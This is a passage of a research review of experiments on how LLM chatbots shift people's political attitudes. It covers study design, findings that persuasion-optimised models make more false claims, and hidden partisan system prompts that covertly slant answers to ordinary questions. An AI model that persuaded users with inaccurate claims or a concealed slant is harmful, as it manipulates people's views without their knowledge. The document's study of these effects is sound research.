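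The baseline also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose that the true effect is 0.4 on a 0-to-10 slider, that answers have a standard deviation of 3.2, and that first and second answers have a correlation of 0.9. An effect of 0.4 equals 4 points on a 0-to-100 scale, or 0.4 ÷ 3.2 = 0.125 standard deviations. Researchers often aim for 80% power at the 5% level. This means that they would detect a real effect of this size four times out of five, and would wrongly report an effect one time in twenty if there were none. The number of people they need in each group is approximately

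n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − r²) ÷ d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations, r is the correlation between first and second answers, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. Without a baseline question, r is set to 0 and each group needs about 1,004 people. With a baseline question, (1 − r²) is 0.19, so each group needs about 191. If researchers recruited 191 people per group but did not ask the baseline question, they would have about a 23% chance of detecting the effect.

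A correlation of 0.9 is somewhat optimistic for many surveys. In Jordan and colleagues' experiments that gave different groups different information, a baseline question reduced the standard error (the typical size of chance error in the estimate) by 31% to 48%, which implies correlations of roughly 0.7 to 0.85. With a correlation of 0.8, the example would need 362 people per group.

### Does the baseline question change the measured effect?

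All this assumes that people respond to the AI the same way whether or not they have just answered a question about the issue. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, tested this in six experiments. They found no significant difference in effects and recommended baseline questions "whenever possible".

Jordan and colleagues repeated the test with 13,163 US adults. Each person took part in six short experiments. Two of these, chosen at random for each person, measured attitudes only once, and the other four measured them twice. One experiment told people that foreign aid makes up about 1% of the federal budget. Among participants from the survey company Prolific, this raised support for foreign aid by 11.1 points on a 0-to-100 scale when people were asked only afterwards, and by 6.8 points when they were also asked beforehand.

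Across all the experiments and samples, asking twice reduced the measured effect by about 20%, with a margin of error from roughly 12% to 29%. The usual remedy, separating the two questions with other material, didn't help, and more distance went with very slightly smaller effects. The reduction was concentrated among people who correctly reported whether their answer had changed, which fits the idea that people who remember their first answer try to stick to it. The researchers treat this as only suggestive, because the treatment affected who reported correctly.

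These results make it less likely that the effect of asking people for their views beforehand cancels out completely when the groups are compared. Wanting to stay consistent with an earlier answer matters little for people in the control group, who have no new reason to change their minds, but it could reduce the change in people who have just heard a good argument.

Even so, the baseline is usually worth having. If it reduced the effect in the example from 0.4 to 0.32, researchers would need 298 people per group, still far fewer than the 1,004 needed without it. Leaving out the baseline would give a more accurate estimate only above about 2,600 people per group, where chance error is so small that the lost 0.08 matters more. *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, a later version of the same study, still recommends repeated questions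 for "many" practical uses, though the earlier version said "most".

None of these experiments involved a chatbot, and their treatments took seconds to read. People may find it easier to change their first answer after a ten-minute conversation. If the 20% reduction also applies to AI studies, those that ask a baseline question slightly understate how much people's attitudes change.

### Demand effects

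A participant who hears an AI argue for stricter gun laws, then answers a question about gun laws for the second time, can probably guess what the study is about. If they change their answer to please the researchers, that change is called a demand effect. Random assignment doesn't remove it, because the control group, who chatted about travel, got no hint about which answer the researchers hope for.

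Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five published designs with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them what the researchers expected to find. This did not reliably change the treatment effects. *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, suggests that people may have failed to act on the hint because they hadn't read it carefully. This objection is weaker for chatbot experiments, in which people write replies for several minutes, but more engaged participants may also be better at guessing the study's purpose.

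Researchers can also create experimenter demand on purpose and measure how much it changes the results. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, did this in 11 classic tasks and estimated bounds that averaged 0.13 standard deviations. They conclude that typical demand effects are probably modest. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, applied strong pressure in opposite directions to the two groups in each comparison and could not eliminate or reverse any of four known effects. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in their review *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

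Much of this evidence comes from economic tasks. Whether a demand effect is "modest" also depends on the size of the treatment effect. On the example's slider, 0.13 standard deviations is 0.42 points, about the same as the treatment effect of 0.4. Demand is therefore unlikely to explain a shift of 10 points on a 0-to-100 scale, but it could explain a shift of two or three.

The trial by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr offers more direct evidence on whether participants change their answers to please the researchers. When participants were told which position the chatbot would argue for and that it would try to persuade them, their attitudes shifted about half as far as when they weren't told. If they had been moving the slider to please the researchers, knowing the chatbot's position should have made the shift larger. But the chatbot spoke for a fictional campaign, so participants might have resisted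 the campaign while still wanting to please the researchers.

Researchers can also make the study's purpose harder to guess. Frantzi and colleagues placed questions about social media and climate change alongside the one about feminism. Using a default model also helps, since it may never state a position for participants to copy.

### Dropout

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but they may not stay comparable if people leave. Suppose each group has 20 people who answer 2 and 180 who answer 7, for an average of 6.5. The AI changes nobody's mind, but the 20 people in the AI group who answered 2 quit because it irritates them. The remaining AI group averages 7.0, which looks like an effect of half a point. Adjusting for baseline answers removes this false effect, because the people who stayed in the AI group also started half a point higher than the other group.

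The adjustment fails if the people who quit are those whom the AI would have pushed away from its position. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants after assignment, with some evidence that losses differed between conditions. Their main results held when they reran the analyses with each missing final answer replaced by that person's baseline answer, which assumes that the people who left would not have changed their views. If 3.5% of the AI group had left and each of them would have moved 20 points away from the AI's position, the average effect would fall by about 0.7 points on a 100-point scale. That difference could account for most of a one-point effect but would hardly matter for a nine-point effect.

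Baseline questions make a survey longer, which might cause some participants to drop out. Diaz and Rossiter (2026) point out in *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* that the promised gain in precision assumes that asking these questions doesn't reduce the number of participants.

### Who answers, and how many questions researchers test

People who click at random usually make an effect look smaller. If a tenth of each group did so, a true effect of 0.4 would shrink to 0.36. Jordan and colleagues excluded anyone who failed at least two of six quality checks, which removed about 12% of respondents from the survey company Lucid but under 1% from Prolific. *Survey item placement has little effect on data quality or treatment-effect estimates* (2026), based on five surveys with 15,159 people, suggests that an experiment's position in a survey matters little, even though attention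 may fade along the way.

It is safest to exclude people before random assignment. If researchers removed participants for writing short replies to the chatbot, they would remove bored people from the AI group but not from the control group. Automated respondents are harder to catch because a current LLM can pass a writing test. If they took part in a chatbot study, researchers would be measuring how well one language model persuades another.

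Most participants in these trials come from online panels that pay people to take surveys. The median Prolific participant in Jordan and colleagues' study had taken at least 30 surveys in the past month, compared with two for members of AmeriSpeak, a panel that recruits people at random. Random assignment still gives a fair estimate of the effect on the people who took part, but the public might respond differently. The fact about foreign aid raised support by 8.9 points on AmeriSpeak, 11.1 on Prolific and 6.3 on Lucid when people answered only once. Quotas for age, sex and party make a sample look more like the country, but its members may still be more or less willing than most people to discuss politics with an AI.

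Testing many outcomes raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. Hewitt and colleagues compared six AI models on 12 topics and found a difference on one, US emissions targets, with a p-value of 0.01. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. With 12 independent tests and no real differences, there is about an 11% chance that at least one p-value will be that low. The difference on emissions targets was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the number of tests.

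Researchers can limit this problem by preregistering their main tests, which means publishing them before collecting data. They can also require stronger evidence when they run more tests. Frantzi and colleagues and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used the Holm correction, which orders the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest is compared with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value is above its threshold. If an experiment tested three policy questions and five human-rights statements, the smallest of the eight p-values would have to be 0.00625 or less before researchers could report any change. Lin and colleagues instead report q-values, which control the expected share of false alarms among the results reported as real.

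## Do views move when the AI is told to persuade?

When researchers tell an AI to persuade people, participants' answers almost always move further towards the AI's position than the control group's do. The largest body of evidence comes from three British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and covered 707 political positions and 19 models. On average across the AI versions tested, a conversation moved people 9.4 points on the 0-to-100 scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Those who had disagreed beforehand moved 15.2 points, enough to take someone from 40 to 55, past the midpoint.

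### What made the AI more persuasive

Developers first pre-train an LLM on a very large amount of text, which gives it knowledge and fluency, and then post-train it, which shapes how it answers. To isolate the effect of model size, Hackenburg and colleagues took open models (which anyone can download and modify) of very different sizes and gave them all the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. They measured size by the computation used in pre-training, and each tenfold increase added about 1.8 points to a model's persuasive effect.

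Model size mattered less among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people's views by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, both probably much larger, moved them by 10.5 and 9.1. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was probably the same size as the March version but moved views by 8.6 points. In a direct comparison, the newer version was ahead by 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 points that the researchers' trend line predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its post-training, so outsiders can't tell which change made the newer version more persuasive.

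The researchers also trained models to persuade. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to build a reward model, a second AI that predicts how much a reply will change the reader's view. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1-8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A small political group could therefore build a fairly persuasive chatbot without the cooperation of a large AI company. Training open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no significant difference.

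The most effective of the eight persuasion strategies in the system prompts told the model to present a lot of facts and evidence. Two strategies did worse than just telling the model to be as persuasive as it could: moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views at length before arguing.

Personal data made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave some models the participant's first answer and written reasons, and in later experiments also details such as age, gender and party. This added 0.4 points on average and no more than one point with any method.

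| Change to the AI | Effect without it (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more pre-training computation (open models) | varies | 1.8 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Reward model picks the replies (open models) | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Reward model picks the replies (company models) | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Prompt that asks for facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
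| Personal data | 8.5 | 0.4 |

A campaign could combine these changes. To estimate the combined effect, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to pick out the conversations with the most persuasive combinations of AI model, prompt and training. These conversations moved people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who had disagreed at the start.

### The cost in accuracy

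The most persuasive versions of the AI also made more false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, then used a version of GPT-4o with web search to score each one from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Two professional fact-checkers scored a sample of 198 messages, and their scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.84. The researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate, and 81% did.

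When the prompt asked for facts and evidence, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy also fell, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Selecting replies with the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. By contrast, training on earlier persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points but barely changed persuasion.

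In the most persuasive conversations, the AI made an average of 22.5 checkable claims, and 30% of them were inaccurate. The averages across all conversations were 5.6 claims and 16%. Someone in one of the most persuasive conversations therefore read roughly seven false claims and 16 true ones, compared with about one false and five true in an average conversation. They may have absorbed more accurate information as well as more misinformation.

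### Chatbots that argue for a candidate

People are harder to move on a presidential candidate than on most of these policies. In the US trial by Lin and colleagues, the chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on the 100-point scale. Voters had heard about both candidates for months, so they probably learned less from a six-minute chat than they would have from one about an unfamiliar policy. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier experiments, without AI, in which voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about.

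The team ran similar trials before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and asked people in all three countries whom they would vote for if the election were that day. The table uses figures from Lin and colleagues' supplement to compare people who talked with a chatbot arguing for one candidate with people who talked with a chatbot arguing for the opponent.

| Country | Candidate | Gap in the share who would vote for the candidate (percentage points) |
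|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

Each gap combines the effects of two chatbots, so one campaign's chatbot would have a smaller effect. In Canada, the share who would vote for Carney rose by 5.0 points among people who talked with the chatbot that argued for him, a little over half of the 8.4-point gap. The gaps also can't be compared directly with the slider results, because they measure how people would vote rather than how strongly they favor a candidate. Moving from 49 to 51 on the slider may change someone's vote, while the much larger move from 10 to 30 would not.

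Lin and colleagues report that their chatbots had larger effects than researchers typically find for traditional video advertisements. But they took the advertisement figures from earlier experiments, which used different participants and procedures. Those participants may have been easier or harder to persuade than people who signed up to talk with a chatbot. Participants in the chatbot trials also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

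In *AI chatbots can persuade voters to change their minds*, a commentary on the trials, Vargiu and Nai (2025) report that the chatbots were less accurate when they supported right-wing positions. They warn that this can happen even when a model is instructed to be truthful, because it may have more information about one side's case than the other's. If two opposing campaigns used the same model with equally honest instructions, their voters could still receive different amounts of false information.

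### Do conversation and tailoring add anything?

A conversation with a chatbot differs from a leaflet in at least two ways: the reader can answer back, and the AI can adapt its case to the reader. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested these features separately in two experiments in May 2024. One asked 1,862 Americans about immigration, and the other asked 1,819 about political topics and teachers' political views in schools. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view in one of four ways:

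- a single message that was the same kind of argument for everyone;
- a single message tailored to details such as the person's age, religion, job and party;
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly, using the same personal details;
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it offered no new arguments and asked questions that might lead people to find their own reasons to change.

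One control group read a message about board games, and another chatted with the AI about them. Comparing the general message with the tailored one shows the effect of tailoring. GPT-4 had the same personal details for the tailored message and the direct conversation, so comparing those two shows the effect of interaction.

The method GPT-4 used made no clear difference. Attitudes shifted by about 2.5 to 4 points on a 0-to-100 scale with each method, except that the motivational interview on immigration had no significant effect. GPT-4 told people nothing new in that interview, so the weak result would make sense if people change their answers mainly because they learn something.

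In the British experiments, unlike those of Argyle and colleagues, a conversation was measurably more persuasive than a single message. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points and one from GPT-4.5 by 6.9, and a conversation with the same model added 2.9 or 3.6 points, about half the effect of the message. Argyle and colleagues could easily have missed a benefit of the same relative size, because half of their effect of about 3 points would be 1.5 points, roughly the smallest difference their experiments could reliably detect.

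The same applies to tailoring, because a gain of 0.4 points would have been far too small for Argyle and colleagues to detect. Some researchers have found larger gains. Argyle and colleagues list an earlier version of Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, among studies that report significant benefits from tailoring. Personal data may help in some settings, but the British estimate is based on far more people and puts the average gain between 0.2 and 0.6 points.

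GPT-4 moved Americans by only about 3 points, while British participants who started out in disagreement moved by 15. This gap is harder to explain, but the questions are probably part of the reason. Argyle and colleagues averaged answers on border spending, the number of immigrants and visas for businesses, so someone GPT-4 convinced about visas might not have changed their answers on the other two. The British questions all concerned the position the AI had just argued for. GPT-4 was also an older model, and many Americans had firm views on immigration in an election year.

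Single messages can still be useful to a campaign because they are cheap and take seconds to read. In three experiments with 4,829 people, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) found that messages from LLMs changed attitudes even on divisive policies such as a ban on assault weapons and a carbon tax (*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*).

### Chatbots against a campaign video

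Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with a campaign video in a single experiment, which avoids the main weakness of Lin and colleagues' comparison. The experiment involved 12,988 Americans in August 2025. Some talked with a chatbot that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate for college, others watched a 43-second video of a person arguing for the same policy, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

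Each point on the five-point scale used by Chen and colleagues equals 25 points out of 100. On the 100-point scale, the human video raised support by 10.4 points and the chatbots raised it by 14.2. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, an older Claude model only matched a human video on the same question. However, the chatbots had more time to make their case, typically writing 614 words over seven turns, many more than a speaker can fit into a 43-second video. The result shows that a chatbot conversation persuades more than a short advertisement, but a longer human appeal might have closed the gap.

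On the other issue, the chatbots argued against raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and moved people by 13.0 points. In November 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment with 6,157 people and mostly newer models, in which each chatbot argued against whatever the participant already believed about tuition or the minimum wage.

| Company | August: tuition | August: minimum wage | November: both issues |
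|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4: 15.9 | 14.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 14.4 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 14.2 | 13.0 | GPT-5: 14.1 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 14.0 | 13.0 | Gemini 3: 13.0 |
| xAI | Grok 4: 12.8 | 11.5 | Grok 4: 10.3 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that Claude models are generally the most persuasive and Grok the least. The evidence is stronger for Grok's ranking, since it had the smallest effect in all four combinations of issue and side in November. Claude's lead is less certain because GPT-5 moved people further on this scale in two of the four combinations, and the overall difference between the two models was only 0.3 points. All the models persuaded people, and a campaign that had to use its second-choice model would lose little persuasive effect.

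### Chatbots against expert humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, who, unlike a video, can respond to what a person thinks. Across ten British policy positions, 4,055 participants had 16,088 text conversations with a human persuader, a persuasive AI, or an AI that chatted about something other than politics. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

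The human persuaders included ordinary online survey workers and the top performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Others were competitive debaters, including four world champions, or professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations. All but the survey workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the ten policy positions and were paid for about eight hours of preparation.

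| Persuader | Effect relative to the control group (points) | Lead of the AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 debaters practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards, their persuasive effect was one point larger, a difference that could be due to chance. The most persuasive person, one of the coached debaters, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI in the same two experiments.

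The rules had some effect on the size of this gap. To keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. A real campaigner could paste in prepared paragraphs. The humans also had to persuade strangers in writing, so the results don't show how the AI would compare with a friend or a doorstep canvasser.

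### Do the facts do the work?

The AI replied in under a second, averaging 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues therefore tested a version of the AI that wrote about as much as a debater and took as long to reply. Its effect was 4.2 points smaller, which left it level with the coached debaters.

A proposed explanation for the result is the number of factual claims. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed but about 12 when slowed down. Participants' ratings of the conversation fit this explanation. Ratings of argument strength and of how much people had learned both fell by about 12 points out of 100, roughly twice as much as ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood.

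On this account, an AI persuades mainly by supplying many relevant facts, rather than by flattering people, telling moving stories or appealing to their weaknesses. The British experiments of 2024 and 2025 had already provided some evidence for this. Prompts that led the AI to make more claims also tended to have larger effects, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in effect due to the choice of model, training and prompt.

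The fit was closer in the newer comparison, where the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in effects across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference between humans and the full-speed AI. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words, so the advantage does not seem to come from length alone.

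Even so, none of these experiments changed only the number of claims. A prompt that asks for evidence can also change an AI's tone, the order of its arguments and how confident it sounds. Slowing the AI down shortens its explanations and makes people wait a minute and a half. Any of these changes could explain part of the effect.

After coaching, debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of between four and five. The slowed AI made about 12 claims but was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. If only the number of claims mattered, the AI should have been well ahead, since going from 12 to 37 claims added about four points. The debaters must have made up for their fewer claims in some other way, perhaps by choosing better facts or answering objections more directly.

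Chen and colleagues also tried the prompt that had worked best in the British experiments. They report that it did no better overall than a plain instruction to persuade when measured by the share of people who ended up on the AI's side. On the full scale, it did better than the plain instruction on both issues in both experiments, but only by 0.1 to 1.6 points, compared with 2.3 points in Britain.

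These averages combine opposite results for different models, even models from the same company. In the August experiment, the prompt raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4 from 14.1 to 16.3 points and lowered that of GPT-4.1 from 14.8 to 12.4. In November, GPT-5 with the plain instruction raised the share of people on its side by 20.4 percentage points relative to the control group, but by only 11.0 with the prompt that asked for facts. This is surprising because two other OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, had gained the most from the prompt in Britain.

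Chen and colleagues then had an AI rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Conversations with more named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. That rating measures how prominent the sources and numbers were, though, and an AI can make many factual claims without citing a source. Calls to action, such as a suggestion to sign a petition, had the strongest association with persuasion. But a chatbot is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who already seems convinced, so the suggestion may be a result of persuasion rather than its cause.

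Lin and colleagues told some of their chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. In Canada, the share of people who would vote for Poilievre rose by 7.2 percentage points after a conversation with the ordinary chatbot that argued for him, but by only 2.5 points when the chatbot avoided facts. The instruction made no significant difference to votes for Carney or for either candidate in Poland. Chen and colleagues add that banning facts might make a model worse at conversation in general, in which case even the Poilievre result would be weak evidence about the effect of facts themselves.

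Together, these results make it likely that people change their answers partly because the AI tells them things they hadn't considered. The evidence that people are always persuaded more when the AI makes more claims is weaker and depends on the model.

### Do false claims persuade?

False claims do not seem to be more persuasive than true ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but the model became no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both the British and the election trials, told Science News that "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). The false claims are probably a by-product of having to keep producing evidence, which leads a model to include weaker material.

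False claims also don't seem to persuade any less than true ones. In the comparison with expert humans, true and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People who read a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up (correlation 0.05). A campaign whose chatbot makes false claims would therefore get little warning from the people who talk to the chatbot. The accuracy of what those people read depends on the company that trains the model and the campaign that writes the prompt.

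### Newer models

The most recent models in these experiments were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, which Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested before the middle of May 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models since then. A more capable model isn't always more persuasive, though. In 2025, GPT-4o was more persuasive than the larger GPT-4.5. There may also be a limit to how much an AI can gain by giving more information. In the comparison with human experts, persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each tripling added about the same amount. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about four points. To add another four, an AI would need to make about 110 claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes, or one every eight seconds, and few people could read that fast and still take in the argument.

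## Do views move when the AI is given a slant but no order to persuade?

A person asks a chatbot, "What is covenant marriage?" The researchers' software adds a hidden instruction telling the model to answer as a conservative who supports covenant marriage. The person sees only their question and a short reply about a form of marriage that is harder to end by divorce. The instruction doesn't tell the model to change the person's mind, and the person is looking for information rather than a debate.

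In most experiments of this kind, people's attitudes moved towards the slant. Some shifts were about as large as those in trials where the AI was told to persuade, although the results are hard to compare closely because the topics and scales differed.

### Partisan answers to ordinary questions

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, recruited 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans and randomly gave each person a liberal, conservative or neutral version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The versions differed only in hidden text that the researchers put before every message. The conservative text began "Respond as a radical right US Republican" and stated a position on the policy. It also included instructions to avoid words such as "Republican" and "conservative", avoid the first person, and keep answers brief.

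To check the slant, the researchers gave each version the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire about economic and social views. The neutral version declined to take a position on 76% of the questions, the conservative version on 6% and the liberal version on none.

In the first task, each participant learned about two obscure policies, one that liberals usually support and one that conservatives usually support. The liberal policies were multifamily housing and the Lacey Act of 1900, a law against trade in illegally taken wildlife. The conservative ones were covenant marriage and international unilateralism, in which a country acts alone in foreign affairs. For each policy, participants rated their agreement with a statement about it, sent the AI between three and 20 messages, and then rated their agreement again. In about 81% of first messages, participants asked what the policy was.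 Only about 6% of participants asked for the AI's opinion.

The table compares each slanted version with the neutral one. Positive numbers mean views moved in the conservative direction, and asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Usual supporters of the policy | Participants | Liberal version | Conservative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | Democrats | −0.85* | 0.98* |
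| Conservatives | Republicans | −0.79* | 0.19 |
| Liberals | Democrats | 0.01 | 1.44* |
| Liberals | Republicans | 0.20 | 1.42* |

These numbers are coefficients from an ordinal logistic regression, a method for outcomes that have an order but no fixed distance between steps. A coefficient of 0.98 means the odds of a larger conservative shift were about 2.7 (e^0.98) times as high with the conservative version as with the neutral one. The coefficients can't be converted into points on a 0-to-100 scale.

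Republicans became less favourable to conservative policies after using the liberal version, and Democrats became less favourable to liberal policies after using the conservative version. But Republicans who used the conservative version did not become clearly more favourable to conservative policies. Fisher and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, since these participants probably agreed with the policies already. Their pilot gives some reason to doubt that explanation. Republicans in both the conservative and neutral groups finished at an average of 1.8 on the conservative side of a scale that ended at 3, which would have left some room to move, though each group had only five Republicans.

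The liberal version had no detectable extra effect on support for liberal policies, because the neutral version had already moved people in both parties in the liberal direction. The experiment had no group without an AI, so it measures only what a slant adds to a neutral conversation. A plain description of a law that protects wildlife may itself be a fairly good argument for it.

Some of the movement comes from people forming a first opinion rather than changing an existing one. Before the conversation, participants could answer "I don't know enough to say", which the researchers scored as 0, but afterwards they had to agree or disagree. The results were the same when the researchers looked only at people who had known nothing about the policies.

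### Advice on a city budget

The same participants also played a mayor dividing a city's leftover money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They proposed a split, received the AI's comments, discussed them and submitted a final split. The hidden text instructed the liberal version to favor more money for education and welfare, and the conservative version to favor more for public safety and veterans.

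The largest changes came from people whose party didn't match the AI's slant:

| Service | Democrats with the conservative version (percentage points) | Republicans with the liberal version (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

These are changes from each group's own first proposal. Fisher and colleagues also found significant differences between the slanted versions and the neutral one in 12 of 16 tests (two parties × four services × two slants).

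Republicans who used the conservative version differed from the neutral group on all four services, so conservatives may still be able to move further right, even though they moved little in the opinion task. The budget task also leaves more room to move, because few people begin by giving everything to the police and veterans.

A changed budget is weaker evidence of a changed attitude than a changed rating would be, because participants may have accepted advice from an assistant that seemed to know about city finances without changing their general views on welfare. About 48% asked for the AI's opinion on the allocation. The task also comes close to persuasion, since an adviser who favors more money for veterans has an obvious reason to argue for it.

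The slant appeared mainly in what the AI emphasised. Fisher and colleagues had GPT-4 label the budget conversations and found that the conservative version focused more on security and safety than the neutral version did, while the liberal version focused more on fairness and the economy. They found no significant difference in the use of persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values or authority, that might have alerted users to the slant.

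### Did knowing about AI protect people?

Fisher and colleagues report that people who knew more about AI were somewhat less affected by the slant, and they suggest education as a remedy, but the evidence is thin. They asked participants whether they knew more or less about AI than the general population, and 49 Democrats and 71 Republicans said more. The only clear result was among Democrats on conservative policies, with a coefficient of −0.79. In the budget task, two differences came close to statistical significance.

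The researchers acknowledge that they did not assign AI knowledge at random. Democrats who said they knew more were about six years younger on average than other Democrats, and Republicans who said they knew more were more often men and had more education than other Republicans. Any of these differences could explain the result.

The analysis also doesn't show that knowledge of AI protects people from the slant, because the researchers describe adding it to the regression as a control variable. In such a model, −0.79 would mean that knowledgeable Democrats moved further in the liberal direction whichever version they used. Testing for protection would require an interaction term, which measures whether the gap between slanted and neutral versions is smaller among people who know more.

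### Defence spending and the claim of backfire

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* was designed to test whether framing the same facts in terms of different values could change people's preferences. The paper describes the frames as pacifist or fiscally conservative. However, the published prompts told both slanted chatbots to appeal to fiscal conservatism, one to support lower military spending and the other to support higher, and neither prompt mentioned pacifism.

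Both prompts also told the model to "persuasively convince the user", so this experiment belongs at least partly with the persuasion trials. Neither prompt included a list of facts, so it is hard to be sure that the chatbots differed only in framing.

On the eight-point scale, where one step equals about 14 points out of 100, the average preference rose by 0.18 with the chatbot that favoured more spending. It fell by 0.25 with the neutral chatbot and by 0.44 with the one that favoured less spending. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the one that favoured more spending raised preferences by 0.43, or about 6 points out of 100. The one that favoured less spending lowered them by 0.19, or about 3 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

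According to the paper's summary, both chatbots shifted people's views compared with the neutral one, but the paper's test supports this only for the chatbot that favoured more spending. The group that heard the case for cuts changed significantly from its baseline. The neutral group also moved in that direction, so the AI's argument may explain less than half of the change.

The researchers also left out 178 of the 514 people they recruited, because of connection errors, unfinished questionnaires or fewer than six messages to the chatbot. If people who disliked an opposing chatbot were more likely to quit, the results would overstate how persuasive it was.

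The study's most striking claim is that people often backfired, or moved away from the AI's position, when the chatbot clashed with their values. It reports this for 12 of 35 conservatives who heard the case for cuts and 32 of 62 liberals who heard the case for more spending. The counts look less dramatic beside those for the neutral chatbot:

| Participants | Chatbot | Wanted less spending afterwards | No change | Wanted more spending afterwards |
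|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 conservatives | For cuts | 8 | 15 | 12 |
| 35 conservatives | Neutral | 6 | 20 | 9 |
| 62 liberals | For more spending | 7 | 32 | 23 |
| 68 liberals | Neutral | 9 | 50 | 9 |

Among conservatives, the opposing chatbot produced only three more increases than the neutral one, which could easily be chance. The paper also describes eight of the 12 as wanting more money for things like technology, healthcare or infrastructure, and as understanding the chatbot's argument as a call to spend responsibly, so they did not really reject what it told them.

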